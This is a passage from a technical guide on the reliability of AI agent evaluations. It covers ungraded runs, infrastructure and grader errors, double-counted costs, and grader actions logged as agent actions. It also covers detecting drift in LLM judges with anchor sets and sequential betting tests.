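Python raises an error if a program tries to add `None` to a number, which reveals the missing value. Some data libraries skip missing values when averaging, so the team should count them first.

Liu recommends printing, next to every score, the share of episodes that were graded. A team should not publish a comparison if the leader's margin is smaller than the rival's ungraded share, because the missing verdicts could reverse the order. For example, Tool-Calling led the Generalist by 13 points, but 49% of the Generalist's episodes had no verdict. Even when a team isn't making a comparison, it should find out why any verdict is missing before it publishes.

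### Errors that are not failures

A run may also lack a proper verdict because something broke. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating AI systems, and none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the headline score. In 31 cases the software dropped such runs without a visible count, in 11 it absorbed them into the score, and in 9 it logged them somewhere else. The cases total 51 because one repository handled errors in two ways. Counting an error as a fail lowers the score, while dropping it usually raises the score if hard tasks cause more errors than easy ones.

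Counting errors as failures can be reasonable. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business workflows, states that it counts API errors and other system errors as unsuccessful trials. This suits a buyer who only wants to know whether the work gets done. But an outage at the provider then lowers a model's score, and readers can't see this without a separate count of errors.

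*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) shows why grader errors should be counted separately from fails. The study compared scaffolds on private coding tasks, and its first full grading pass produced 85 grader errors because a disk was full. Arjmandi cleared the results of 114 suspect runs and graded them again, which left no grader errors and 792 verdicts: 380 passes, 404 fails, 7 timeouts and 1 patch that the grader could not apply. If the grader had recorded the 85 errors as fails, the overall score would have been about five percentage points too low, assuming those runs would otherwise have passed at the average rate.

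In an earlier phase of the study, the project's OpenAI credit ran out, and 72 consecutive GPT-5.5 runs, out of 256 planned, ended in similar errors. Those runs contain no information about the model's ability to write code.

To keep such cases apart, the harness should store how the run ended and what the grader returned in separate fields. The team can then apply fixed rules:

| What happened | What to record | What to do |
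|---|---|---|
| The answer breaks a format that the task required | Fail, with the reason | Count it |
| The parser can't read a format that the task allowed | Grader error | Repair the parser and grade again |
| The agent reached its time or step limit | Limit reached, plus any verdict | Follow a rule fixed in advance |
| The provider, network or disk failed during the run | Infrastructure error | Run the task again |
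| The grader crashed or timed out | Grader error or timeout | Grade the stored output again |
| The session ended without a call to the grader | Ungraded | Grade the stored output |

Runs that reach the time limit need their own grading rule because the agent may have finished the work before it was stopped. In Arjmandi's study, 81 graded runs reached the 20-minute limit, and 22 of them had already produced a patch that passed. A document written before the study counted timeouts as failures, but the grader scored whatever patch it found. Both rules are defensible, but they measure different things, so the report should include which one applies.

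Repeating failed runs can also bias the results, because a team may be quicker to excuse the failures of a model it likes. The team should therefore set the rules for repeats, including a limit on their number, before anyone sees the results.

The team should not publish until it knows the cause of every error. It should also calculate the score twice, once counting errors as fails and once leaving them out, and hold back any ranking that changes between the two. DeepSeek V3.2 had by far the most trouble in Arjmandi's study. Of its 80 final attempts, 30 ended in agent errors and another 29 reached the time limit. Its score was 19.7%, 19.2% or 17.5%, depending on how the study counted runs without a pass or fail. Every other combination of model and scaffold scored above 43%, so DeepSeek came last under all three methods.

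### Grading a sample again

After an evaluation, the team should draw a random sample of stored runs, grade them again in a new process and compare the verdicts with those in the results file. This can reveal that a disk filled up halfway through the evaluation or that a verdict was saved under the wrong task. If a sample of 100 runs shows no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the grader is a program, the team should delay publication until someone has explained every changed verdict. An LLM judge changes some verdicts even when nothing is wrong, so the team should compare its rate of changes with the rate measured during validation.

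A separate program that works out the verdict from the raw evidence is a stronger check. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for tests in which data changes while an agent is working. In one task, a clinic moves an appointment after the agent has read its location, and the agent should book it at the new location. A wrong booking is evidence against the agent only if the move happened after the agent saw the old location and the agent received every screen it was supposed to get.

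EnvOS therefore checks whether a run is valid before scoring its outcome. If the provider rejects a request, the team can replace the run, up to a limit set in advance. A valid run that uses up its allowed actions counts as a failure. Before any agent runs, EnvOS also checks the test itself. These checks can return a pass, a violation, or a "monitor error", which means that the check could not reach a result. A monitor error never counts as a pass, and it keeps the task out of the evaluation.

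After each run, separately written code reconstructs the verdict from the archived screens, actions and database records. This code agreed with the main evaluator on all 123 counted runs, 72 in an insurance workflow and 51 in the clinic. In the clinic runs, the code could not independently confirm that the appointment fitted the calendar. The same team wrote both programs, and both read the same archive, so their agreement doesn't rule out errors in the archive.

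For this reason, Kadu and colleagues also deliberately damaged copies of the archive. Their pipeline accepted none of 26 corrupted runs as clean. In a second set of 39 corrupted runs, made by an external generator, it caught 25 and missed 14. Simple log checks for obvious faults caught 4 of the 39.

This kind of check needs a complete record of each run. When *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) removed the screenshots from the records that two LLM judges were reviewing, 12 of one judge's verdicts and 13 of the other's changed, and each judge found only about half as many false fails. If a sampled run can't be graded again because evidence is missing, the team should treat its verdict as unconfirmed.

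### Costs counted twice

Many leaderboards report what a run cost, which also needs checking. HAL's logging library recorded some model calls twice, once for a wrapper function and once for the provider call inside it. Both entries had the same response and token counts, and HAL added them together. Liu found that the reported usage was exactly double the true amount in 70 of the 134 runs with logs and correct in 46. One run of 50 airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.1 appeared on the leaderboard at $149.98 but had cost $74.99, and either amount is believable for that many tasks.

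HAL's cost error depended on the scaffold and the provider, so it made some agents look too expensive compared with others. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten runs with one scaffold had correct costs, while most runs with the other two showed about twice the real amount. HAL had removed duplicate calls when preparing transcripts for its own log analysis, but not when calculating costs.

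Each response from a provider normally has an identifier, so a few lines of code can find duplicates.

```python
calls = [c for c in log if c.response_id]
unique = {c.response_id: c.cost for c in calls}
ratio = sum(c.cost for c in calls) / sum(unique.values())
```

The ratio should be 1. If it isn't, the costs should not be published. A ratio of exactly 2 almost certainly means that the log contains every call twice.

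This test misses double counting within a single call. Providers charge less for input that they have cached from an earlier request. Some software includes cached tokens in the input total and some lists them separately, but Arjmandi's harness added them to the total in both cases. For a run with 1,000 input tokens, including 900 read from the cache and 50 written to it, the harness counted those 950 twice and recorded 1,950. The first version of the study reported that, with Claude Opus 4.8, one scaffold cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as another. Arjmandi withdrew that ratio, and the corrected estimate is 1.3 to 1.6.

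The provider's bill is the best independent check on recorded costs. Arjmandi's corrected total for OpenAI was within 2–4% of the money that left the account. The total for Anthropic was 25–29% too low, probably because 58 runs ended without a usage record. Either scaffold could have been cheaper, depending on which one accounted for the unrecorded spending. A team should hold back a cost comparison whenever the unexplained part of the bill is large enough to reverse the result.

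### Who wrote each logged action

HAL's published records also contain actions that the agent did not take. When τ-bench's grader replays the reference solution, the step that altered Chen's database, it also adds its own tool calls to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of HAL's 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete reference solution.

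These records include the grader's actions, so a researcher who counts the actions or trains a model on them is partly studying the grader. When Liu replayed the recorded actions exactly as stored, they reproduced the recorded score in 70% of the records whose reference solution has at least two steps. When Liu removed the grader's actions, the figure rose to 92%.

Deleting the end of each record doesn't always remove the grader's actions. They usually come last, but the Generalist sometimes sent its closing message after the grader had run, which left the grader's actions in the middle of the record. In the first analysis, Liu looked for them only at the end and missed 73 episodes.

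The reliable way to know who took each action is to record its author, whether the agent, the simulated user, the grader or the harness, when the action happens. The grader can also keep the actions it replays in a separate list. A script can check the labels by comparing the actions marked as the agent's with the tool calls in the model's raw output. The team should not release the records if any action has no author or if the script finds a mismatch.

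### What HAL corrected and what it left

Liu reported the three problems on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all of them on its own archive and added notices to the leaderboard. According to the cost notice, some rows count the same response twice. HAL now describes the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound, not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, and warns users to remove the reference solution's actions from the records.

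By 3 November, HAL had not recalculated the costs, and the archived records still contained the grader's actions. People who downloaded the data before October have no notice of the errors. Liu suggests putting a machine-readable list of known errors inside the dataset, so that every copy includes the corrections.

Each score also needs a record of the evaluator that produced it, including the versions of the grading code, tasks and answer key. For an LLM judge, the record should also include the model and prompt. Without this record, nobody can tell which scores a later repair to the evaluator affects. Liu found that newer versions of τ²-bench's evaluator gave different scores to the same stored runs.

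A version field is only useful if the harness records the version in it. Arjmandi's harness had a field for the exact software image in which each agent ran, but all 891 rows contained "unpinned". By contrast, Kadu and colleagues stored fingerprints of 29 sets of files along with the relevant software images, and their harness would not start if anything had changed. Results should not be published if a version is missing or if a ranking mixes versions without disclosure.

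### Reporting a range when evidence is missing

Some runs remain undecided after all these checks, for example because the harness never saved the final state of the database. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, propose reporting a range instead of guessing. They turn each benchmark's own definition of success into a checklist and compare it with the stored evidence. A record counts as a supported pass if the evidence confirms the success, as a fail if the evidence contradicts it, and as unknown if the evidence can't decide. With P supported passes, U unknown records and N records in total, the pass rate lies between

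P / N and (P + U) / N

The lower bound on the pass rate counts every unknown record as a fail, and the upper bound counts every one as a pass. If 180 of 300 records are supported passes and 20 are unknown, the pass rate is between 180/300 = 60.0% and 200/300 = 66.7%. Dropping the unknown records would give 180/280 = 64.3%, which is right only if they would pass as often as the others. For HAL's Generalist, treating the ungraded episodes as unknown gives a range of about 30% to 79%, and its pass rate after Liu's replay was 43%.

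Gao and Zhou applied the method to five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range that the evidence supports | Unknown records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% |
| τ³-bench retail | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

AndroidWorld, which tests agents on a phone, has a wide score range because many records lack the phone's final state. More complete records would help narrow it. The τ³-bench range is narrow, but the reported score is six points above it because the stored evidence contradicts some of the passes, so the grader needs to be repaired.

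The range assumes that the supported passes and fails are correct and that every unknown run has a right answer that somebody could have established. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) describes five runs for which the second assumption doesn't hold. The agent needed a reply from the requester to know what a document should contain, and no reply came, so there was no agreed outcome to grade against. A range for these runs would only describe the labels. The study also lists two interrupted runs separately instead of counting them as unknown.

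The range doesn't include sampling error, so it is not a confidence interval. In the example with 300 records, adding the usual 95% margin at each end widens it from 60.0–66.7% to about 54–72%. If extra safeguards are required from 65%, as in the earlier example, even the narrower range doesn't settle whether they are needed. The developer can recover the missing evidence, run the undecided tasks again, or treat the upper bound as the score and apply the safeguards.

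## Detecting changes in an LLM judge during continuous evaluation

A version field in the results file won't reveal a change in the judge if the judge's name stays the same. Many teams use a judge hosted by a provider, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update the weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that customers use. The judge may therefore have changed since the team validated it.

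A one-off evaluation may end before the LLM judge changes, but continuous evaluation can run for months. In continuous evaluation, a judge scores the answers of a live product and the team tracks the average score.

### How often hosted models change

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between calls, so the researchers compared neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI, which had 19 of the endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models.

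No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. A jump in the log probabilities doesn't prove that a model would grade differently, because new hardware can also cause one.

An older and better-known study, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), found that GPT-4's behaviour shifted considerably within months. Chauvin and colleagues note that it compared versions that were openly different, so it is good evidence that a new version can behave very differently, but not that providers make such changes silently. *Test Before You Deploy* nevertheless cites one of its results, a fall from 52% to 10% in the share of generated programs that ran directly, as a change without a new version.

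The team may also change the judge itself. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* warns that developers often treat prompt edits as harmless tidying, but that editing the judge's prompt can change an evaluation's conclusions.

### Why a falling average is ambiguous

As with the pass rates in the first section, a lower average score can come from worse answers or a harsher judge. Collecting more scores makes it more certain that the average fell, but doesn't show why.

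*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at Netflix that checks short texts explaining why a member might like a title. When a text fails, the model that wrote it revises it. Kong and colleagues treat a lasting drop in the pass rate of first drafts as a sign that the writing model has got worse, rather than that the judge has drifted. But a judge that had become stricter would also fail more first drafts, so the drop alone can't rule out judge drift.

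To separate the two explanations, the team needs outputs that the product can't change.

### The anchor set and the gap

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes monitoring the judge with an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs with frozen human labels. The team running the evaluation sets these outputs aside before monitoring starts and keeps them out of all other calibration. At regular intervals in the live stream, the team draws one anchor at random and has the current judge score it. The anchors stay the same even if the product gets worse or its users ask new questions. If the judge's average score on them moves by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

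With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the method computes a gap for each rubric:

gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

The judge's score minus the human score lies between −1 and 1, and the formula rescales this difference to a gap between 0 and 1. A gap of 0.50 means the two scores agree, and a lower gap means the judge was harsher. If people gave an answer 0.75 and the judge gave it 0.50, the gap is 0.375.

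The baseline is the average gap over the whole anchor set when monitoring starts. A judge that has always been harsh has a baseline below 0.50, and its constant harshness does not trigger an alarm. Errors in the human labels do not trigger one either, because they affect the baseline and the later gaps equally.

### Testing for a change by betting

The gap of a single anchor reveals little, since a judge disagrees with people about many outputs. Li therefore accumulates the evidence with a betting process. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before each anchor that its gap will be below the baseline. Each result multiplies the gambler's wealth by

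1 + λ(baseline − gap)

where λ is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, the gap equals the baseline on average, the factor averages 1, and no way of betting makes money in the long run. If the judge has become harsher, the gaps are lower on average, and a suitable bet makes the wealth grow exponentially. A second gambler bets on a more lenient judge, with the sign reversed: 1 + λ(gap − baseline). (Li's text describes the two directions the wrong way round, but the equations are clear.)

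*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains why a gambler's wealth can serve as evidence. If the gambler makes a lot of money betting at the odds implied by a hypothesis, we have reason to doubt those odds.

For the game to be fair, the gambler must choose λ using only past gaps, and λ must be small enough that the wealth can't become negative. With a baseline of 0.50, the largest allowed λ is 2. Li sets λ to roughly the average past difference between the gap and the baseline, divided by the average of the squared differences, so the bets stay small until the gaps move away from the baseline.

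In a fair game that starts with a wealth of 1, the probability of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. If it were higher, a gambler could stop on reaching 100 and expect to hold more than 1, which a fair game doesn't allow. This result, Ville's inequality, applies to the whole game, so the team can check the wealth after every anchor without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

With R rubrics there are 2R gamblers, two for each rubric. The monitor raises an alarm when any of them reaches 2R/α. Each has at most an α/(2R) chance of ever reaching it by luck, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most α.

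```python
def rescore(anchor):
    for r in rubrics:
        gap = (judge(anchor, r) - anchor.human[r] + 1) / 2
        for d in (+1, -1):           # +1: harsher, -1: more lenient
            wealth[r, d] *= 1 + bet(past[r], d) * d * (baseline[r] - gap)
        past[r].append(gap)          # only after both bets are settled
    return max(wealth.values()) >= 2 * len(rubrics) / alpha
```

For example, five rubrics and α = 0.1 give a threshold of 100. The baseline on one rubric is 0.50. After a change, every gap on that rubric is 0.44, which means the judge now scores 0.12 below the human labels. With λ = 1, each anchor then multiplies the wealth by 1.06. The judge re-scores one anchor for every five live items.

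| Anchors since the change | Live items | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 200 | 10.3 |
| 60 | 300 | 33.0 |
| 79 | 395 | 99.8 |
| 80 | 400 | 105.8 |

The wealth reaches the threshold after about 79 anchors, or 395 live items (strictly, the 80th anchor takes it past 100).

Real gaps vary, which delays the alarm. If they alternate between 0.24 and 0.64, they still average 0.44, but each pair multiplies the wealth by 1.26 × 0.86 = 1.084 instead of 1.06² = 1.124, so the alarm takes about 115 anchors, or 575 items. A bigger bet helps less when the gaps vary. With λ = 2, the alarm would come after 41 anchors if every gap were 0.44, but after about 102 with these alternating gaps.

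A gambler can also lose money before the judge changes. If the wealth has fallen to 0.1 by then, the noise-free example takes 119 anchors instead of 80. Li's simulated judges change after 60 anchors, so the experiments don't show how quickly the method would react after a year of monitoring without a change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops betting methods for detecting changes that may come late. In one version, summarised in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), a new gambler starts at every step and the detector adds up their wealth. Gamblers who start shortly before the change have little time to lose money before it happens. In exchange, the guarantee limits how often false alarms occur instead of the chance that one ever occurs.

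### The guard window

To explain a fall in the product's scores, Li combines the anchors with a second monitor on the live stream. A cheap judge scores every live item, and the strong judge, which the anchors test, scores a sample. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of scores. The monitor has a separate betting process for each rubric and topic, because an overall average can hide a decline in one topic. In one of Li's tests, a version that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline of this kind.

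A harsher judge lowers the live scores too, so the live monitor may raise its alarm before the anchors do. If the team blamed the product at that moment, it would be wrong. Li's rule therefore allows the anchors a further W items, called the guard window, to raise their own alarm:

- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchors raise an alarm before the live monitor, or no more than W items after it, the verdict is "judge". An anchor alarm alone also gives "judge".
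- If the live monitor raises an alarm and the anchors stay quiet through the guard window, the verdict is "system", meaning the product.

With a guard window of 300 items, the rule works like this:

| Live monitor's alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Item 800 | Judge |
| Item 900 | Item 700 | Judge |
| Item 600 | Item 800 | Judge |
| Item 600 | Item 1,000 | System |
| Item 600 | None | System |

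With a window of 150 items, the third case would become "system". A longer window gives slow anchors more time, but the team must wait longer before it can blame the product.

Only one of the two possible mistakes has a guaranteed limit on its probability. If only the product has changed, a "judge" verdict requires a false alarm from the anchors, which has a probability of at most α however long the window is. If the judge has changed, a "system" verdict occurs whenever the live monitor raises an alarm more than W items before the anchors do, and the mathematics doesn't limit the probability of this to α. Li claims in the conclusion that there is a guarantee against blaming the product for a change in the judge, but the proof covers only the opposite mistake.

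### What the experiments found

Li tested the method in simulations on two public datasets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains assistants' answers rated on five rubrics, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts rated on four. Li ran 60 simulated streams per condition, each with 1,200 items, and any change took effect at item 300. The main configuration had 200 anchors, with one re-scored for every five live items, and the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 30% of the live items. Each monitor had an α of 0.1.

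Two changes to the judge were realistic. The first replaced the original model with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on most rubrics. The second kept the original model but gave it a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered average scores by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR.

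| What changed | Correct verdicts, HelpSteer2 | Correct verdicts, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model (more lenient) | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge prompt (harsher), window of 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Product only | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The new model never led to a "system" verdict, but this is weak evidence for the attribution rule because the live monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't trigger it. The result does show that anchors can detect a small change, although slowly, with a median delay of 498 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR.

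The harsher prompt is a better test because it lowers the live scores. The product also got worse in half of these runs, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict for those too. On HelpSteer2, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a window of 50 items, 18 with 150 and 10 with 300. On TL;DR, where the prompt had a larger effect, the errors fell from 5 to 1 to 0. (Li's abstract reports 240 of 240 correct for TL;DR, but the detailed results cover 120 runs.) The method detected no fewer product declines with the longer windows.

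With too few anchors, the rule usually attributed a change in the judge to the product. Li simulated a judge that scored 0.25 lower. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 live items, the rule made this error in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five items, it did so in 0 runs on HelpSteer2 and 6 on TL;DR. With the smaller anchor set, the new judge model was also detected in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

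Improving the live monitor without adding anchors makes it more common to blame the product wrongly. On HelpSteer2, the share of runs with this error rose from 3% to 33% as the strong judge scored more of the live items, because the live monitor reached its threshold sooner. Li therefore advises choosing the live monitor first, then adding enough anchors to reveal a judge change before that monitor reaches its threshold, and then lengthening the guard window to catch most of the remaining errors.

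The main configuration cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every live item. The cheap judge contributed 0.125, the sample of live items 0.30 and the anchors 0.20, for a total of 0.625. With the 300-item window, the cost on HelpSteer2 was 0.68 to 0.71, and the 110 correct verdicts came from this more expensive setup. These costs include only judge calls, not human labels.

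A busy product doesn't need to re-score an anchor for every five items. At 100,000 items a day, that rate would produce 20,000 anchor scores, when the noise-free example needed only 80. Both monitors can sample less often, as long as the number of anchor scores stays high relative to the number of live items the strong judge scores. In Li's main configuration, the ratio was two to three.

### False alarms from repeated testing

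A simpler monitor uses a z-test, a standard test for a difference between averages, to compare recent anchor gaps with the baseline. Li ran this test at the 5% level after every new anchor. It raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the unchanged TL;DR streams, compared with 3% for the betting method on both. Among the runs in which the judge changed, the z-test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 10 of 60 TL;DR runs.

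The 5% applies to a single test at a sample size chosen in advance. A team that tests after every observation is more likely to get a significant result by chance. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) describes the same problem in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page. If the experimenter keeps checking until a result is significant, the chance of a false alarm eventually reaches 100%. Even with 10,000 observations, it can be more than twice the intended rate.

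Later simulations also show that checking an ordinary test repeatedly raises its false alarm rate. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) repeatedly tested 10,000 pairs of identical versions, and the ordinary test's false alarm rate approached 100%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) checked simulated survey data after every ten respondents. Ordinary tests again gave far too many false alarms, while the false alarm rate of a test designed for continuous checking stayed below 5%.

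The z-test reacted sooner to the new judge model on HelpSteer2, with a median delay of 130 items against 498, but it also raised false alarms on most unchanged streams, so its speed is of little use to a team. Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, an established method for detecting changes, and set its threshold using 60 separate unchanged streams. This test kept false alarms to 8% and 3% but detected the new model in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

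### Where anchors can mislead

Li's results come from one preprint, and nobody has yet reported using the method on a live product. Li collected each judge's scores once and replayed them in the simulations, so the unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores vary from call to call, so the baseline is slightly uncertain. If the baseline is a little wrong, the game is no longer quite fair, and a long-running monitor could eventually raise an alarm even though the judge hasn't changed. Scoring each anchor several times at the start reduces this error. Both judge models in the version test were from the Gemini family, so other judges may need more anchors.

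Anchors can only show how the judge treats similar outputs. Suppose a judge becomes harsher only on programming answers, which make up 10% of the anchor set. A shift of 0.06 in their gaps moves the average gap by only 0.006. In the noise-free example with λ = 1, the alarm would then take 770 anchors instead of 80. If the set contains no programming answers, the change will never trigger the alarm. A separate process for each topic would show changes within that topic more clearly, but each process would receive fewer anchors and need a higher threshold.

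The rule can also return "system" when neither the product nor the judge has changed. This happens if users start asking questions whose answers the judge has always graded too harshly, because the live scores fall while the anchor scores stay steady.

HelpSteer2 and its human ratings are public, so a future judge may have seen these anchors in training. Its scores could then move closer to the human labels on the anchors but not on new outputs. Private anchors reduce this risk, and the team should also keep them out of any work on the judge's prompt. Requests to grade the anchors should look like ordinary grading requests, because a provider could recognise monitoring traffic and treat it differently, as Chauvin and colleagues point out.

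Human labels also go out of date when a team changes its standard. At Netflix, reviewers found recurring problems that the criteria didn't cover, and the team changed its labelling guidelines in response. After such a change, the anchors still show whether the judge has changed, but agreement with their old labels no longer shows that the judge is right. The team then needs to relabel the anchors and calculate a new baseline.

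The rule returns "judge" even if the product has also changed, because Li treats the live monitor's alarm as unreliable once the judge has changed. With the harsher prompt and the 300-item window, it returned "judge" in 53 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs where both had changed. A team that took this verdict to mean the product was fine would have missed a real decline in all 53.

The method also tracks only averages. If a new judge raises half of the scores and lowers the other half by the same amount, the average gap stays the same, but the ranking of outputs may change completely. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mistral Small gave 93% of research proposals the same score. Its scores no longer separated most of the proposals, which an average may not reveal. A team can watch for such changes by also tracking how widely the anchor scores spread and how well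 they correlate with the human labels.

### Scheduled re-scoring

A team can avoid the betting process by re-scoring the whole anchor set on a fixed schedule and comparing each anchor's new score with its original score, using a paired t-test like the one in Sunkavalli's 20-essay monitor. Because each anchor is compared with itself, differences in difficulty between anchors don't affect the comparison. The team needs human labels only to check whether the new scores are closer to people's.

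Repeated testing requires a stricter significance level for each test. With 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%. Dividing 5% by 52 gives a level of about 0.1% for each test, which keeps the yearly chance at or below 5%. At that level, with 200 anchors and a standard deviation of 0.15 for the differences between new and old scores, the weekly test would flag an average shift of about 0.035 or more. It would detect a true shift of 0.05 at the first check about 92% of the time. At Li's price of $0.00156 per call to the strong judge, each check would cost about 31 cents.

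For many teams this is the better starting point because it is easier to explain and to implement correctly. However, a judge that changes just after a check can score a week's traffic before anyone notices, which is a serious problem if its verdicts determine what users see. The betting method can raise an alarm at any time, and the team doesn't have to fix the number of checks in advance.

A team can shorten the delay by running Chauvin and colleagues' one-letter test every hour and re-scoring the anchors whenever the log probabilities jump. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that the hourly tests would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The test requires a provider that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

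Under either schedule, the anchors can stop resembling the traffic, so the team also needs fresh human labels. Kong and colleagues took about 300 new explanations each week, including ones the judge had rejected, and sampled newly added titles more heavily. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority decided its label. The researchers then measured how well the judge and each rater agreed with the majority. An alert would sound if the judge's agreement fell more than two standard deviations below the average rater's.

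If three raters agree with the majority on 94%, 90% and 86% of the items, the average is 90%, the standard deviation is 4 points and the judge must reach 82%. If they agree on 91%, 90% and 89%, the judge must reach 88%. The limit allows for weeks when the raters also find the items difficult, but with only three raters, chance can move it a lot.

The judge stayed above the limit throughout the five-week trial, so Kong and colleagues have tested their response to an alert only offline. The check also requires at least 900 ratings a week, and an alert wouldn't show whether the judge or the traffic had changed. Re-scoring an anchor set at the same time would help show which had changed. If agreement falls on fresh items but the anchor scores stay the same, new kinds of content are the more likely cause. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a software package, describes a similar arrangement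 for weekly labelled batches, with a sequential test that stays valid however many batches the team checks.

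## Finding out whether the model or the evaluator changed

Li's monitor can attribute a falling score automatically, but most investigations start when someone notices an unexpected score. The model, the harness and the evaluator may all have changed since the last score, and the team has to find out how much each contributed. It can do this by changing one at a time, starting with the comparisons that need no new model runs.

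### The order of work

| Step | Cause it tests |
|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the outputs and note all versions | None, but every later step depends on it |
| 2. Check that the grader scored every run | Missing verdicts, outages and other errors |
| 3. Score the stored old outputs with the current evaluator | A change in the evaluator |
| 4. Run the old model again in the current harness | A change in the harness or the provider |
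| 5. Read a random sample of changed verdicts | Whether the evaluator has a defect, has drifted or follows a revised standard |
| 6. Record the finding and its confidence | None |

The team freezes the old and new outputs by copying them, with their transcripts, to a place where nobody can overwrite them. It also records the versions of the model, harness, grading code, oracle, rubric and judge. Repairs should wait, because if an engineer fixes a parser while a colleague is re-scoring the old outputs, the team won't know which version of the evaluator produced the new scores.

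The checks for ungraded runs and infrastructure errors come second because they take minutes and can end the investigation.

In the third step the outputs are fixed, so a different score must come from the evaluator. With an LLM judge, some of the difference may be chance. Grynets and colleagues had a judge grade the same items repeatedly at temperature zero, and it changed its verdict on 16.2% of them. The team should score the old outputs at least twice with the current judge and use the disagreement between the repeats as a baseline. An unchanged score doesn't rule out an evaluator bug that only the new model's outputs trigger.

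The fourth step keeps the model and the evaluator fixed. The team grades the new run of the old model with the current evaluator and compares the result with the score from step three. If several runs all score higher than that, or all score lower, the harness or the provider has probably changed.

In the fifth step, a reviewer who knows the subject reads verdicts that changed in either direction, without knowing which evaluator or model produced them. If the new verdicts break the written specification and the grading code has changed, the likely cause is a defect. If nobody changed the code, rubric or prompt, judge drift is more likely. If the new verdicts follow a rubric or answer key that someone edited, the change is a revision. The reviewer should also read some verdicts that stayed a pass, since the old and new evaluators may both accept the same wrong output.

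### Evaluator faults that looked like agent failures

Grynets and colleagues adopted a similar order after their evaluators gave misleading results. Their testbed includes an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. They ran the originals from 34 files (216 units of code) on a real Oracle database and checked whether the translations behaved the same way.

During one outage at the model provider, the evaluator recorded 109 units as failed translations. In another run, 41 units were "blocked": the agent never attempted them because a unit they depended on had failed. About 32 of them depended on code that had installed correctly but that the evaluator then removed because a test made it raise an error. In some cases, Oracle raises the same error by design.

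The researchers then read all 61 units that one run had marked as failed and used the Oracle database to settle cases that depended on its behaviour.

| What the failed unit contained | Units |
|---|---|
| A real translation defect | 27 |
| A correct translation that raises the same error as Oracle | 14 |
| A test input that Oracle also rejects | 8 |
| Code that the harness could not test properly | 8 |
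| A declaration with no PostgreSQL equivalent | 4 |

The agent was at fault in fewer than half of these units. A quicker first pass had counted 32 defects because it treated every early-stage failure as a defect, without anyone reading the failures.

The evaluator also passed bad work. In a later run, the agent's own checks accepted 114 units, but 25 were wrong or impossible to verify. One translation updated a row that Oracle leaves unchanged. Before that run, the team had changed the agent's prompts and corrected the evaluation environment. The number of demonstrably correct units rose from 98 to 108, but the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from the prompts. The number of real defects also rose, from 43 to 56, because 32 previously blocked units ran for the first time.

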